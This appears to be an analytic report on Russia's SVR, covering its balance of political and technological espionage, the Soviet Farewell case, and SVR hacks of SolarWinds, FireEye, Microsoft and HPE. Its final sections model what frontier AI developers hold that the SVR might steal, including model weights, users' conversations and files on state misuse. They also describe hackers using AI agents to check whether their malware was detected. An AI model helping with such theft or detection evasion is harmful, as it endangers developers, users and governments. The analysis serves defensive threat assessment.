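Primakov gave the SVR the image of a think tank. As part of this, the SVR published four open reports between 1993 and 1998 on subjects such as the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons, according to Agentura.ru's *Circling the Lion's Den*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's SVR* notes that Primakov also hinted in interviews at undisclosed successes in technical intelligence, especially on defence technology. This is weak evidence, because the SVR was short of money and he had an obvious motive to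 drop such hints. It does suggest that the SVR's public image was more political than its work.

The effect on the public record could be large. Suppose the SVR ran 50 operations for political secrets and 50 for technology, and that 40 percent of the political operations became public but only 10 percent of the technological ones did. Outsiders would know of 20 political cases and 5 technological ones, and would conclude that the SVR spent four-fifths of its effort on politics when the true share was half.

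Even a complete list of the SVR's operations would be a poor measure of how much it values political intelligence over technology, because a service that valued them equally would still run more political operations. Every country has a foreign ministry, while only a few companies make the most advanced product of a given kind, so there are more political targets. Political secrets also go out of date. The SVR needs to steal a working design only once, but a minister's position on sanctions may change next month, and the SVR then has to go back for the new one.

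These objections considerably weaken the argument from hacking cases, but they weaken the evidence from inside the SVR much less. Neither the size of the political section nor Putin's "first of all" depends on which victims go public, and Moscow's instructions to the illegals didn't become political because the FBI read them. Each of these pieces of evidence has its own weakness. The staffing evidence comes from people who saw only some stations, for example, and the instructions are from 2009. But they were not all produced by the same process, and like the hacking cases they indicate that politics comes first, though how far ahead it is remains uncertain.

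### Whether the war has changed the order

Most of this evidence predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war has given Moscow new reasons to want both kinds of secret. In his 2024 article, Riehle argues that Russia now collects strategic intelligence to support the war and its own standing in the world. One example is voting in the United Nations General Assembly. Resolutions condemning the invasion won between 141 and 143 votes, but the resolution that removed Russia from the Human Rights Council won only 93, with 58 abstentions, and a call for Russia to pay reparations won 94, with 73 abstentions. Riehle thinks Russian intelligence probably learned beforehand which governments were wavering so that diplomats could press them. He also thinks the SVR in particular was working hard before the 2023 expansion of BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South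 Africa.

These are reasonable guesses about what Russia needed to know, but they don't show what the SVR did. Countries often abstain from votes that could hurt their interests, even without pressure from Moscow. In another case, Russia asked Brazil to extradite the illegal Sergey Cherkasov a week before the United States indicted him. Riehle writes that a Russian service, probably the SVR, "undoubtedly" knew the timing of the American request. That is too confident, because Russia had good reason to ask for Cherkasov quickly anyway.

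The evidence is firmer that Moscow still needs political intelligence on Washington. Russia's government spent 2025 trying to repair relations with the new US administration, but the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) judges that Moscow still regards the United States as its principal adversary. A government negotiating with its main adversary wants to know its real position. Hosaka (2026), in *Constrained yet Dangerous*, also treats the second Trump presidency as the first topic under Russia's strategic political intelligence.

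The demand for technology has also grown. Sanctions have made it harder for Russia to buy machinery, electronics and research, and *Russian spies are more aggressively trying to steal Western technology* (Burrows, 2026) cites European intelligence officials who described increasingly aggressive attempts to steal them. Christoffer Wedelin of the Swedish Security Service said that "all of the security and intelligence services in Russia" were helping. If so, the SVR is involved, but it doesn't necessarily have the largest share of the work. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service says the GRU is active in importing goods for the arms industry, and Hosaka also says the GRU handles sanctions evasion for that industry. Military intelligence could therefore take on much of the new work, and the SVR's priorities could stay in the same order.

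Sanctions also make political and technological intelligence harder to separate. Russia can't plan its purchases of chips or machine tools without knowing what Western governments will ban next, and finding that out is the political section's job. Technology has therefore probably moved closer to politics in the SVR's priorities since 2022, without overtaking it. An AI developer could interest the SVR just because of what it knows about a government's plans, even if nobody in Russia could use its models.

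## Stealing science and technology for the Russian state

The KGB's foreign directorate, which became the SVR, collected political secrets but also had a large department that stole science and technology on written orders from Soviet industry. Outsiders know a good deal about this department because one of its officers gave its paperwork to France. Its record gives an idea of what Russian spies can obtain when the state badly wants technology, and of what the state must already have to benefit from the theft.

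### How a ministry's need became a theft

The fullest public account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It names no author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that the CIA had written it, remarking that the recipient "may find the graphics and style familiar". The Pentagon wanted defence contractors and foreign governments to guard their technology better and planned to send them thousands of copies, so the writers had a reason to dwell on Soviet successes. The report's description of the procedure is more reliable, because it reproduces entries from the Soviet lists.

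The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, was at the top of this system. It was a small group of ministers who oversaw all Soviet weapons production. A theft usually began much lower down, in a design bureau. Soviet rules required engineers to compare every major project with the best Western equivalent, so they tended to know what they lacked. They asked their ministry for a machine, a blueprint or a manual, and the VPK compiled requests from 12 industries into a list of collection requirements. An entry typically listed the ministry that wanted the item, the agency that had to get it and the most the state would pay. Many also named the foreign company that had the item, and sometimes a person there.

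In the mid-1970s, for example, the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which made mainframe computers, wanted the technical documentation for three models of the IBM 370 and data on the operating system no older than 1974. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and named IBM in the United States as the source. Three ministries jointly submitted another requirement, for the digital memory of a cruise missile's computer. The VPK marked it "most critical" and allowed up to 170,000 rubles. The money came from a national fund of about half a billion rubles a year, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

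According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology managed the foreign currency for legal purchases and tasked the intelligence services with acquiring what it couldn't get openly.

Within the KGB, Directorate T handled such tasks. It had about 1,000 officers, most with scientific training. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in units called Line X, mostly as science attachés or trade officials. They recruited employees of Western companies and joined Soviet delegations on factory tours. One visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The East European services helped too. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981, and the Pentagon's study estimates that his material advanced Soviet technology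 by about five years.

Stolen material went to the State Committee's Technical Center, which a declassified US assessment in the National Archives describes as the clearing house between the collectors and the ministries. The ministries assessed what they received, and the VPK compiled the results into an annual report for the government and the Communist Party, counting the requirements met and the rubles saved. The VPK also sent copies of the report to the collectors' headquarters, so the KGB learned how well it had met the ministries' needs. In the IBM case, Soviet industry used the 370 as the model for Ryad, its own family of computers.

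### The Farewell documents and the 1985 figures

Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the material Line X collected, exposed Directorate T. French intelligence called him "Farewell". Weiss, who served on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff, writes in his memoir *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed and handed over 4,000 documents. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

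Weiss writes that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that all the collectors together met only about a third of more than 3,500 requirements each year in the early 1980s. Both could be right, because unmet requirements stayed on the list. Collectors who met a third of the outstanding requirements each year would, after three years, have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, of the requirements they started with. But Weiss doesn't say what period his figure covers, and Line X may have done better than the other collectors. Both accounts probably draw on Vetrov, so they don't confirm each other.

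The Soviet Union acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year, but used only around half the hardware and a fifth of the documents in military research. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified. Spies mattered more for the most valuable material. The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners were involved in about 90 percent of the acquisitions that Moscow judged most significant.

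The GRU often met more requirements than the KGB, probably two to ten times as many for five of the ministries. One of the five was the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which was responsible for large computers as well as radars, and there the GRU's lead was about two to one. The study attributes the GRU's success partly to its bolder style and its clearer understanding of what the customer wanted. So even at the height of Line X, a Soviet technology theft was weak evidence of KGB involvement.

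Most of the companies on the Soviet lists built weapons and aircraft. Of the 100 largest US defence contractors, the Soviets named General Electric, Boeing and Lockheed most often as sources of technology. Nine of the top ten were in aerospace, and IBM was joint 19th. A count of mentions understates IBM's importance, because one set of its manuals could help a whole computer industry, while an aircraft maker might be named once for every component. Still, leading the computer industry didn't automatically make a company a top KGB target.

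Soviet ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, less than the roughly 2.5 billion that the VPK would have set aside at half a billion a year. The comparison is rough because much of the fund must have gone unspent and the reported savings cover only part of what the ministries received. But the main gain was probably time. In the study that Gates enclosed, the Soviets estimated that documents on the US F-18 fighter saved them five years in developing aircraft radars, which was worth far more to the air force than the 35 million rubles recorded beside that estimate.

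### What the customer had to bring

Soviet atomic espionage is the clearest case of stolen science going to a programme that could use it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, passed on details of the plutonium weapon, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. By then it had spent years building reactors and plants to make plutonium, and its own physicists could check what Fuchs sent. His information shortened a project that the state was already determined to finish.

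Even technology that the Soviet Union had bought legally could sit idle outside the favoured sectors. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* found that defence and energy projects put imported technology to use promptly, but most other sectors were slow to do so. No single body coordinated the process, and officials kept factory managers from talking to foreign suppliers, so workers often installed the equipment wrongly. These problems should be worse with stolen equipment, because there is no supplier to ask.

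Computer chips were a favoured sector, but theft didn't close the gap with the West. Soviet engineers copied the Intel 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept the American part number. The 1985 study estimates that the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, largely because of smuggled factory equipment. However, it predicts that denser chips would take much longer to copy and that the gap would widen again. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years, according to Weiss. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but Sagdeev had less reason than the Pentagon to exaggerate Soviet success.

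The recipients of stolen technology also have to be able to tell whether it works. In January 1982 Weiss proposed that the CIA use Vetrov's shopping list to supply Line X with products that looked genuine but would fail later. By Weiss's account, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss calls the operation a great success, though he has an interest in saying so because it was his idea. But the reasoning is sound. If the Soviets trusted what they stole, some of it would break, and if they discovered the trick, they would have to doubt everything else Line X had brought them.

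So the Soviet Union benefited most when the customer had money, engineers and a project already under way. But four-fifths of the documents its spies collected went unused. A spy service may well take technology in case it proves useful, but it is less likely to keep returning for more, or to spend years on a source, if nobody at home is asking for it.

### The SVR's own record

No documents comparable to Vetrov's have come out of the SVR, so it is unclear how a ministry's request reaches its officers today. But Putin confirmed in a 2022 speech at its headquarters that helping Russian industry is still part of the SVR's job.

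The evidence from the American technology industry is limited and weak. Gavin Wilde, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council, told The Record in 2022 that he would "wager" the now-closed Russian consulates in San Francisco and Seattle had been prime locations for collecting intelligence on technology companies. One suspected member of the ring of illegals broken up in 2010 had worked at Microsoft as a software tester. US authorities deported him without charging him with espionage, and it isn't known whether he meant to spy on Microsoft or just needed a job as cover.

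The Dutch case is much stronger. In December 2020 the AIVD, the Netherlands' security service, announced that it had disrupted the work of an SVR officer at the Russian embassy in The Hague. He had built a "substantial" network of sources, all of whom worked or had worked in the Dutch high-tech sector, and he paid some of them for information. His interests included artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology. A second SVR officer at the embassy supported him, and the Dutch government expelled both.

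In this case, a Western service named the SVR, described the officer's work as scientific and technical espionage, and listed AI among the things he wanted. The SVR committed two officers under diplomatic cover, money, and the time needed to win over a group of engineers, which suggests that it gave the operation some priority. AIVD thought it very likely that the sources had harmed their organisations, and sent official reports to several companies and a higher education institution so that they could respond.

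The case's relevance to frontier developers is less clear. AIVD didn't disclose what kind of AI the officer asked about, where his sources worked or what they gave him. This was two years before ChatGPT's release, and "artificial intelligence" at a Dutch engineering company could easily have meant software that inspects parts on a production line. His other two subjects are the sort of thing an electronics ministry would request, and AIVD notes that all three have uses in weapons. It isn't known who in Moscow wanted the information, but the combination of subjects suggests somebody in industry or defence rather than somebody interested in chatbots.

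A few months earlier, in July 2020, the British, Canadian and US governments had accused the SVR's hackers, known as APT29, of targeting organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines, and judged it highly likely that the hackers wanted to steal research. Russia denied the accusation. It was hurrying to finish its own vaccine, Sputnik V, which it registered in August before completing large trials. There is no public evidence that stolen data helped. But hackers best known for reading diplomats' email had turned to vaccine research within months of the virus appearing, so the SVR may not keep to its usual political targets if the Russian state suddenly needs something technical.

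Outsiders saw no such turn after Putin's speech. Within about two months, Microsoft said the group was targeting government bodies and non-governmental organisations. The security company Mandiant told The Record that the hackers had kept up multi-year attacks on organisations with data of interest to the Russian government, which could include data on technology. Two months is a short time to judge by, and neither company would have seen a source like the ones in The Hague.

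### What European officials warned of in 2026

European services now describe a Russian hunt for technology that sounds a lot like the Soviet one. The Swedish Security Service's *The threat against Sweden is constantly changing* (March 2026) refers to an "insatiable need for knowledge, technology, and products" that could strengthen Russia. In May 2026, officials from Sweden, Finland and Estonia gave the Associated Press a fairly specific account of what Russia wants. The article, by Burrows, also quoted the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

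| Official | What Russia is seeking | Possible connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christoffer Wedelin, Sweden | Machine tools, factory equipment, research on advanced weapons such as the Gripen fighter, civilian cameras and lasers that could go into weapons | Camera systems may contain AI vision software, but Wedelin mentioned only cameras |
| Juha Martelius, Finland | Space, quantum, Arctic and marine technology, sanctioned computer technology, software updates for machine tools | "Computer technology" could include chips for AI |
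| Anne Keast-Butler, Britain | "Western tech", without further detail | None stated |
| Kaupo Rosin, Estonia | Nothing specific; Rosin's quoted remarks concern Russia's economy and the war | None stated |

Nobody on this list named AI. Most of the goods would help a factory make weapons or would go into the weapons themselves. The exceptions are mainly Martelius's long-term subjects, which he linked to keeping pace with the West over decades, and AI would have fitted naturally among them. Its absence is only mild evidence that AI is not a target, since he was giving a reporter examples, not quoting a collection requirement.

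Keast-Butler's omission is more interesting because she talked about AI at length in the lecture the article quotes. The full text, in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), covers AI's effect on warfare, its use in GCHQ's own work and the agency's partnerships with frontier AI labs. Her remarks on Russia mention undersea cables, cyber attacks, sabotage and assassination attempts, but not stealing AI.

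She spoke of Russian "attempts to smuggle Western tech", which the Associated Press paraphrased as stealing. Smuggling usually means buying a banned product and shipping it through a third country. In May, for instance, Swedish police arrested two people over a company in Turkey that had sent dozens of shipments of metalworking machines to Russia. Russia needs the machines themselves, which a spy couldn't supply by taking photographs.

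The Soviet Union ran its equipment smuggling largely separately from the VPK's collection of one-off samples and documents. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes a trade programme that acquired more than 2,500 pieces of chip-making equipment in about ten years, much of it through brokers. One broker, the West German Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. Some evidence suggested that the GRU took part in more of these deals than the KGB. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, the GRU plays an active role in similar imports today. The warnings of May 2026 may therefore be more relevant to the GRU than to the SVR, whose officer in The Hague was seeking knowledge.

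The Estonian service reports that Russia has increased its production of artillery ammunition more than seventeenfold since 2021 while neglecting almost every sector outside the military. The military is therefore the customer with money, and a service that steals for it would look first for things an arms factory could build or an army could use. Drone technology fits that description, and The Insider reported in September that hackers linked to the SVR had stolen it from manufacturers. A general-purpose language model is a less obvious choice, though a military staff could find uses for one.

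KCSI's *If you can't beat them, steal* goes further and argues that the Soviet habit of stealing, adapting and deploying Western technology already extends to AI. But its examples show Russians using products that were available to them, not stealing them. They include GRU malware that queried a Chinese open-weight model, and Russian hackers who used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to write code. The article is right that copying a model is easier than smuggling a machine tool. That also helps explain why its examples don't include theft, since anyone can download an open-weight model without stealing it.

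### Theft for the state and theft for companies

A spy service can steal technology because the state needs it, or steal a competitor's secrets to help a domestic company make more money. The Soviet Union had no private companies to favour, so almost everything Line X took was for the state. Russia has a market economy, and the SVR's instructions allow for some of both. EUISS (2015), a paper from the European Union's security research institute, cites a directive from Putin "to protect the economic interests of Russian companies abroad" and the law on helping the country's economic and scientific progress.

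The vaccine case makes the distinction hard to apply in Russia as well. A state institute developed Sputnik V, and Russia's sovereign wealth fund marketed it abroad, where it competed with Western vaccines. If APT29 did steal useful data, the data helped both a government facing an epidemic and a seller seeking export contracts. Because the state owned both the institute and the fund, ownership doesn't show which purpose came first.

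A more useful question is whether the state would have wanted the theft without the sales. For a vaccine in the summer of 2020 it surely would have, because Russia needed doses for its own population whether or not it exported any. This was therefore primarily theft for the state. By contrast, if the SVR stole a Western bank's pricing software to help a state-owned Russian bank win customers, the theft would serve a commercial need even though the government owned the bank.

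The known cases suggest that the SVR steals mainly for the Russian state, not to enrich Russian companies. If so, the market value of an AI model matters much less than whether a ministry, an arms maker or one of the services has asked for it and could use it. If the SVR stole mainly to enrich companies, it would be drawn to whatever was worth most on the market, and the leading AI models would be near the top of its list.

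## What the SVR took from the technology companies it entered

Since 2020 the SVR's hackers have broken into several large American technology companies. What they took is the closest public guide to what they would look for inside an AI developer. They mostly wanted information the companies held about other people, or a way into other networks. They also took some technology, but nearly all of it was useful for further hacking, and there is no public sign that Russian industry had asked for it.

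### Whom the hackers chose after SolarWinds

Hackers secretly altered an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations use to manage their computer networks, and about 18,000 customers received it in 2020. The White House (2021) formally blamed the SVR the following April and said that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this judgement. The SVR denies involvement.

The update gave the hackers a way into far more organisations than they went on to exploit. Microsoft (2021), in its annual review of digital threats, estimates that they went further into roughly 100, or about one in 180 of those exposed. US officials counted at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to NBC Philadelphia. The two figures needn't match, because the hackers also entered some organisations that used Microsoft's software but not SolarWinds's, as Menn and Bing (2021)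 report in *Hackers in SolarWinds breach stole data on US sanctions policy, intelligence probes*.

Only the hundred or so that the SVR went on to explore count as its targets. The hackers also had a way into all the others, so their choice of which to explore is good evidence of intent.

Microsoft found more than 40 of its customers among the organisations the hackers chose. According to CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Compromised 40-plus Microsoft Customers*, 44 percent of these customers were in the information technology sector, 18 percent were government agencies, and 18 percent were think tanks or non-governmental organisations. So the hackers picked more than twice as many technology companies as government agencies, at least among Microsoft's customers.

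This is better explained by the access these companies offered to other targets than by a desire for their technology. Anne Neuberger, then the top White House official for cybersecurity, warned that the hackers had breached technology companies whose products could help them launch more intrusions. For example, they stole a private key, a piece of data that proves to other computers that a program is genuine, from the email security company Mimecast and used it to pose as Mimecast's software and approach its customers. Technology companies may also have been common among Orion's users, in which case the 44 percent would reflect SolarWinds's customer list as well as the SVR's preferences.

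How the hackers used their access to the government is better documented. Menn and Bing write that the hackers obtained information on US policy for sanctioning Russian individuals, on counterintelligence investigations and on the response to COVID-19. People who worked on the government's investigation said they could see some of the hackers' search terms, including "sanctions".

Nobody has publicly identified a specialist AI developer among the hundred, but this is weak evidence about whether the SVR would target one. If 20 of the 18,000 customers had been AI companies, hackers choosing a hundred customers at random would have picked 0.1 of them on average, and hackers ten times as likely to choose an AI company would have picked about one. Many victims also kept quiet, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission opened a broad inquiry because some listed companies were reluctant to explain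 their exposure. The SVR also had much less reason to single out an AI company in 2020 than it has now.

### FireEye's tools and Microsoft's source code

FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for governments and businesses, was one of the hundred. In December 2020 it announced that hackers had stolen its "red team" tools, the programs its staff used to imitate attackers when testing a customer's defences. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) attributes the theft to the SVR and warns that the tools could help hackers attack computers worldwide.

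FireEye (2020) expected the thief to gain little. The tools relied on well-known methods and contained no "zero-day exploits", which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. FireEye had already released many of the tools to the public, and it now published hundreds of countermeasures against the whole set. The company had an interest in playing down the damage, but it also said it had not seen anyone use the stolen tools.

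The hackers apparently wanted mainly information about FireEye's government customers, and took its tools because they were available. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, wrote that the attacker "primarily sought information related to certain government customers", according to Fortune (2020). The hackers could use such tools themselves, so they didn't need a ministry or a factory to request the theft.

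At Microsoft, the same hackers looked at source code, the instructions programmers write to create software. Microsoft (2021) reported in February that the hackers had seen only a small part of its code and had never gained access to all the code for any one product. In nearly all the collections of code they entered, they viewed only a few files, which they had found by searching. They downloaded some code for Azure (Microsoft's cloud computing service), Exchange (its email server) and Intune (which manages a company's phones and laptops). The Azure code included parts of its security and identity systems.

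Microsoft concluded from the search terms that the hackers were looking for "secrets", meaning passwords, keys and other credentials that programmers sometimes leave in code by mistake. It found no working credentials for its live systems in the code they had reached. Someone planning another break-in would naturally start with credentials and the identity system. Building a rival to Azure would have required far more code than the hackers took. They had only a few weeks before Microsoft shut them out, and they kept trying to return until early January 2021, so the small amount they took may partly reflect a lack of time, though that wouldn't explain what they searched for.

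### The mailboxes at Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

The hackers got into Microsoft again in late November 2023, this time into its corporate email. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that Midnight Blizzard had entered a very small percentage of the accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and had taken some messages and attachments. The investigation indicated that the hackers were "initially targeting email accounts for information related to Midnight Blizzard itself".

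Microsoft doesn't explain how it knew that the group was looking for information about itself. The company also had some reason to prefer this explanation, because customers would find it less worrying than a search for their own data. But the explanation fits the choice of security and legal staff, who would know about an investigation into the group, though it fits the choice of senior leaders less well, since their email covers everything the company does.

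That mail probably included a good deal about OpenAI, a frontier developer. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied most of its computing, and Microsoft's leaders were closely involved when OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, that same month. Microsoft has not said whether the hackers read anything about OpenAI. The mail would have been an excellent source if the SVR had wanted to know about frontier AI above all, but the only early target Microsoft reported was information about the hackers themselves.

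In January Microsoft also said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, AI systems or customers' environments. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used information from the stolen email to enter some of its source code repositories and internal systems. They were also trying credentials that customers had shared with Microsoft by email, and had increased some types of break-in attempts as much as tenfold in February. The March statement doesn't mention AI systems.

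Some of the stolen messages were Microsoft's correspondence with US government agencies. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive from the agency that protects civilian government networks, called this a "grave and unacceptable risk". It ordered the affected agencies to work out what the stolen emails contained and replace any exposed passwords and keys by 30 April. HSToday reported in January 2026 that CISA had closed the directive because it judged that the agencies had achieved its objectives.

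The group also entered Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and networking equipment to businesses. The attacks on HPE and Microsoft may not be related, according to *Microsoft Says State-Sponsored Attackers Accessed Senior Leaders’ Emails* (Crouse, 2024). HPE told US regulators in January 2024 that the hackers had taken data from a small percentage of its mailboxes, belonging to staff in cybersecurity, sales and other departments. At Microsoft, too, the group entered the mailboxes of cybersecurity staff. HPE's sales staff would have known about its customers, though HPE didn't say what the hackers wanted from the sales mailboxes.

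### What the stolen material was for

The table sorts what the hackers took or looked for by its most likely purpose.

| Purpose | What the hackers took or looked for | Evidence for the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' confidential information | FireEye's information on government customers; federal agencies' correspondence with Microsoft | Strong at FireEye, where the chief executive called it the main aim; weaker at Microsoft, where the hackers may have come across the correspondence while looking for something else |
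| Routes to other targets | Mimecast's private key; credentials in Microsoft's code and email | Strong, because the hackers used the key and tried to use credentials from the email |
| Knowledge of what investigators know | Email about Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft; mailboxes of security staff at HPE | Fairly strong at Microsoft; at HPE it rests only on whose mail the hackers took |
| Product technology | FireEye's testing tools; parts of Azure, Exchange and Intune | Weak, because all of it also had a use in hacking |

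In an October 2021 review, Microsoft sorted the information taken from SolarWinds victims by the hackers' likely aims: learning about government policy, getting better at avoiding detection, and planning further operations. It listed source code under the last two, and had no category for helping Russian industry.

However, Microsoft inferred these aims mainly from whose accounts the hackers had entered, and it wrote only that they "may have acquired" the information. If the hackers entered an engineer's account, Microsoft could not tell from that alone whether they wanted passwords or designs. Their interest in COVID-19 is similarly unclear. Microsoft listed it under policy, and Menn and Bing's sources also spoke of the US response to the disease, but ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers stole US sanctions policy data, Microsoft confirms* describes the same item as research. If it was research, it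 would fit with the SVR's suspected attempts to steal vaccine data that year.

CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations* names information technology companies among the SVR's main targets, along with governments and think tanks. The SVR targets governments and think tanks for what they know about policy, but the pattern suggests that it targets technology companies largely to reach their customers. Being a technology company therefore wouldn't by itself put an AI developer like OpenAI near the top of the list. It would belong with the other technology companies to the extent that it holds governments' information or has access to their systems.

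### The counterintelligence motive

An intelligence service with a counterintelligence motive wants to learn what others know about its spies and operations. With that knowledge, it can abandon an exposed account before investigators use it as evidence, warn an agent, or change a method that no longer works. It can also continue whatever investigators haven't noticed.

The clearest sign that the SVR wants to learn what its targets know about it is its interest in Microsoft's file on Midnight Blizzard, but the motive was visible earlier, in the SolarWinds hack. One person involved in the SolarWinds investigation told Menn and Bing that the exposure of counterintelligence cases against Russia was "the worst of the losses". Suderman (2021) of the Associated Press reported that the hackers had also reached the email of Homeland Security staff whose jobs included hunting foreign threats. Chris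 Krebs, the former head of CISA, described the hackers' thinking as "I want to know what they know about me".

AI developers have also recently begun to look for spies and criminals among their users, ban them and publish accounts of what they did. Anthropic did this in September 2026 to hackers who were apparently from Midnight Blizzard. It may know more about that operation than a security firm would, because it could also see the hackers' planning, while a security firm usually sees only the traces that hackers leave on a victim's computers.

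The hackers could learn from the published report that Anthropic had found them, but not which mistake had given them away or whether Anthropic was still watching their other accounts. Anthropic also says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, so its correspondence might show what the FBI or Microsoft had worked out. The group evidently cares about being detected, since it had AI agents check whether security products had spotted its malware.

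If the SVR entered an AI developer for this reason, it would probably target the mailboxes of investigators, lawyers and the executives who deal with government. It would have little interest in the researchers who train the models. The best time would be before the company acted, while the hackers could still save their accounts, but they would need to suspect by then that somebody was watching them. A ban would confirm that suspicion and give them a reason to find out what else the company knew.

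Microsoft has suggested a more aggressive version of this motive. After it and FireEye led the public response to SolarWinds, it warned that hackers might in future "move early to handicap high-profile cybersecurity teams" to delay discovery. This was a guess about what the SVR might have learned. The SVR's known activity at Microsoft in 2023 was reading email.

The counterintelligence motive is probably weaker for AI developers than it was for Microsoft. Microsoft runs the email of many of the governments that the SVR spies on and has tracked the SVR's hackers for years, so it can threaten almost all of their operations. An AI developer can threaten only operations that use its models. Hackers who lose an account can open another under a new name, or switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can watch them. Either may be easier than breaking into a developer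 to learn how it caught them. But if the best closed models give hackers a large enough advantage, they will want to keep using them and will have a strong reason to learn how the developers detect misuse.

### Where the comparison fails

Microsoft's source code was mainly valuable for what it revealed about getting into other people's systems, since a Russian ministry that wanted to run Exchange could install a copy without the code. Model weights are the working product itself, although they contain no passwords and reveal little about a customer's network. The hackers' lack of interest in copying Azure is therefore poor evidence that they would ignore the weights of a frontier model.

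FireEye's testing tools are a closer match to model weights. They were finished products that worked without the company's help, and the hackers took them although they had mainly come for something else. The SVR might treat weights the same way. Hackers who entered a developer to read its email could also copy a model if they could reach it, especially one that was good at hacking, because they could then use it without the developer watching. But taking a frontier model would require more deliberate effort, because its files are very large and running it needs expensive hardware, while FireEye's tools were probably easy to copy and ready to use.

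The companies also differ in how useful they are for reaching other organisations. Microsoft's products check the identity of employees in many organisations, so a stolen credential can open a government's mailboxes. An AI developer gives a spy this kind of access only if its customers have connected its models to their files and systems. More customers are doing this as they hand work to AI agents, which brings the developers closer to Microsoft's position than they were in 2023, when the SVR's hackers read Microsoft's email.

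## What frontier developers hold that the SVR could want

The SVR's hackers were interested in Microsoft mainly as a way to reach its customers. AI developers are becoming more useful for that purpose, but they also hold things the SVR might want for their own sake, such as the models and what millions of people have typed into them.

Whether any of this is worth stealing depends on who in Russia would use it, how long it would stay useful, whether there is an easier way to get it, and whether the developer would notice. A company that discovers a theft can often stop the thief from benefiting, for instance by closing an account, and the SVR's hackers prefer to stay hidden anyway.

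| Holding | Likely Russian customer | How soon it loses value | Available elsewhere? | Would the developer notice the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hackers and armed forces; AI companies, if they can run them | Months to a year or so | Partly, through paid access, distillation and open-weight models | More likely than with anything else here, because the files are huge |
| Training methods and research results | AI companies and institutes | Weeks to years | Partly, from published papers and former staff | Probably not |
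| Unreleased models and their test results | Hackers for the model; political leaders and armed forces for the results | On release or publication | Rarely | Perhaps for the model; probably not for a document |
| Software flaws found by models | Hackers in all three services | Weeks to months, as makers repair them | Often, because other models find flaws too | Perhaps only when someone exploits the flaws |
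| Users' conversations and account records | SVR for officials; FSB for exiles and journalists | Weeks for policy, years for personal secrets | Often, from the user's own device | Perhaps for bulk copying; rarely for one account |
| Files on state-backed misuse | The service that the files describe | When the operation ends | Partly, from published reports, Microsoft or governments | Perhaps, but late |
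| Correspondence with governments | Political leaders | Weeks to months | Yes, from the governments | Perhaps, but late |
| Personal data on staff | Officers who recruit sources | Years | Mostly | Probably not |

The second column is largely inference, because no Russian collection requirement for any of these things has become public. Russia seems to draw up its requirements carefully. "They really know what they need," Christoffer Wedelin of the Swedish Security Service told the Associated Press, in an article SecurityWeek ran as *Russian Spies Are Aggressively Seeking Western Technology as Sanctions Bite, Officials Say*, but he was talking about factory equipment and research and didn't mention AI.

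### Weights, methods and unreleased models

Model weights seem the most obvious target. RAND, an American research organisation, focused a 2024 study of theft from AI companies on weights because they combine everything that went into training. Reproducing GPT-4 from scratch would have required similar data, OpenAI's methods and computing that reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who had the weights would have needed only the model's general structure and hardware, and could have run the model for an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words.

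An intelligence service can already rent a frontier model under a false name, as the hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard did. If it had the weights, it could use the model without any company reading its requests, filtering them or banning it. That would be most useful to hackers and the armed forces. An analyst who needs stolen meeting minutes summarised doesn't need the best model, and can get the same secrecy by running an open-weight model on the service's own computers.

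The size of the weights also gives the developer a better chance of catching the thief. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. At ten megabits per second, two terabytes would take about 18 days to copy, compared with less than half an hour for a two-gigabyte mailbox.

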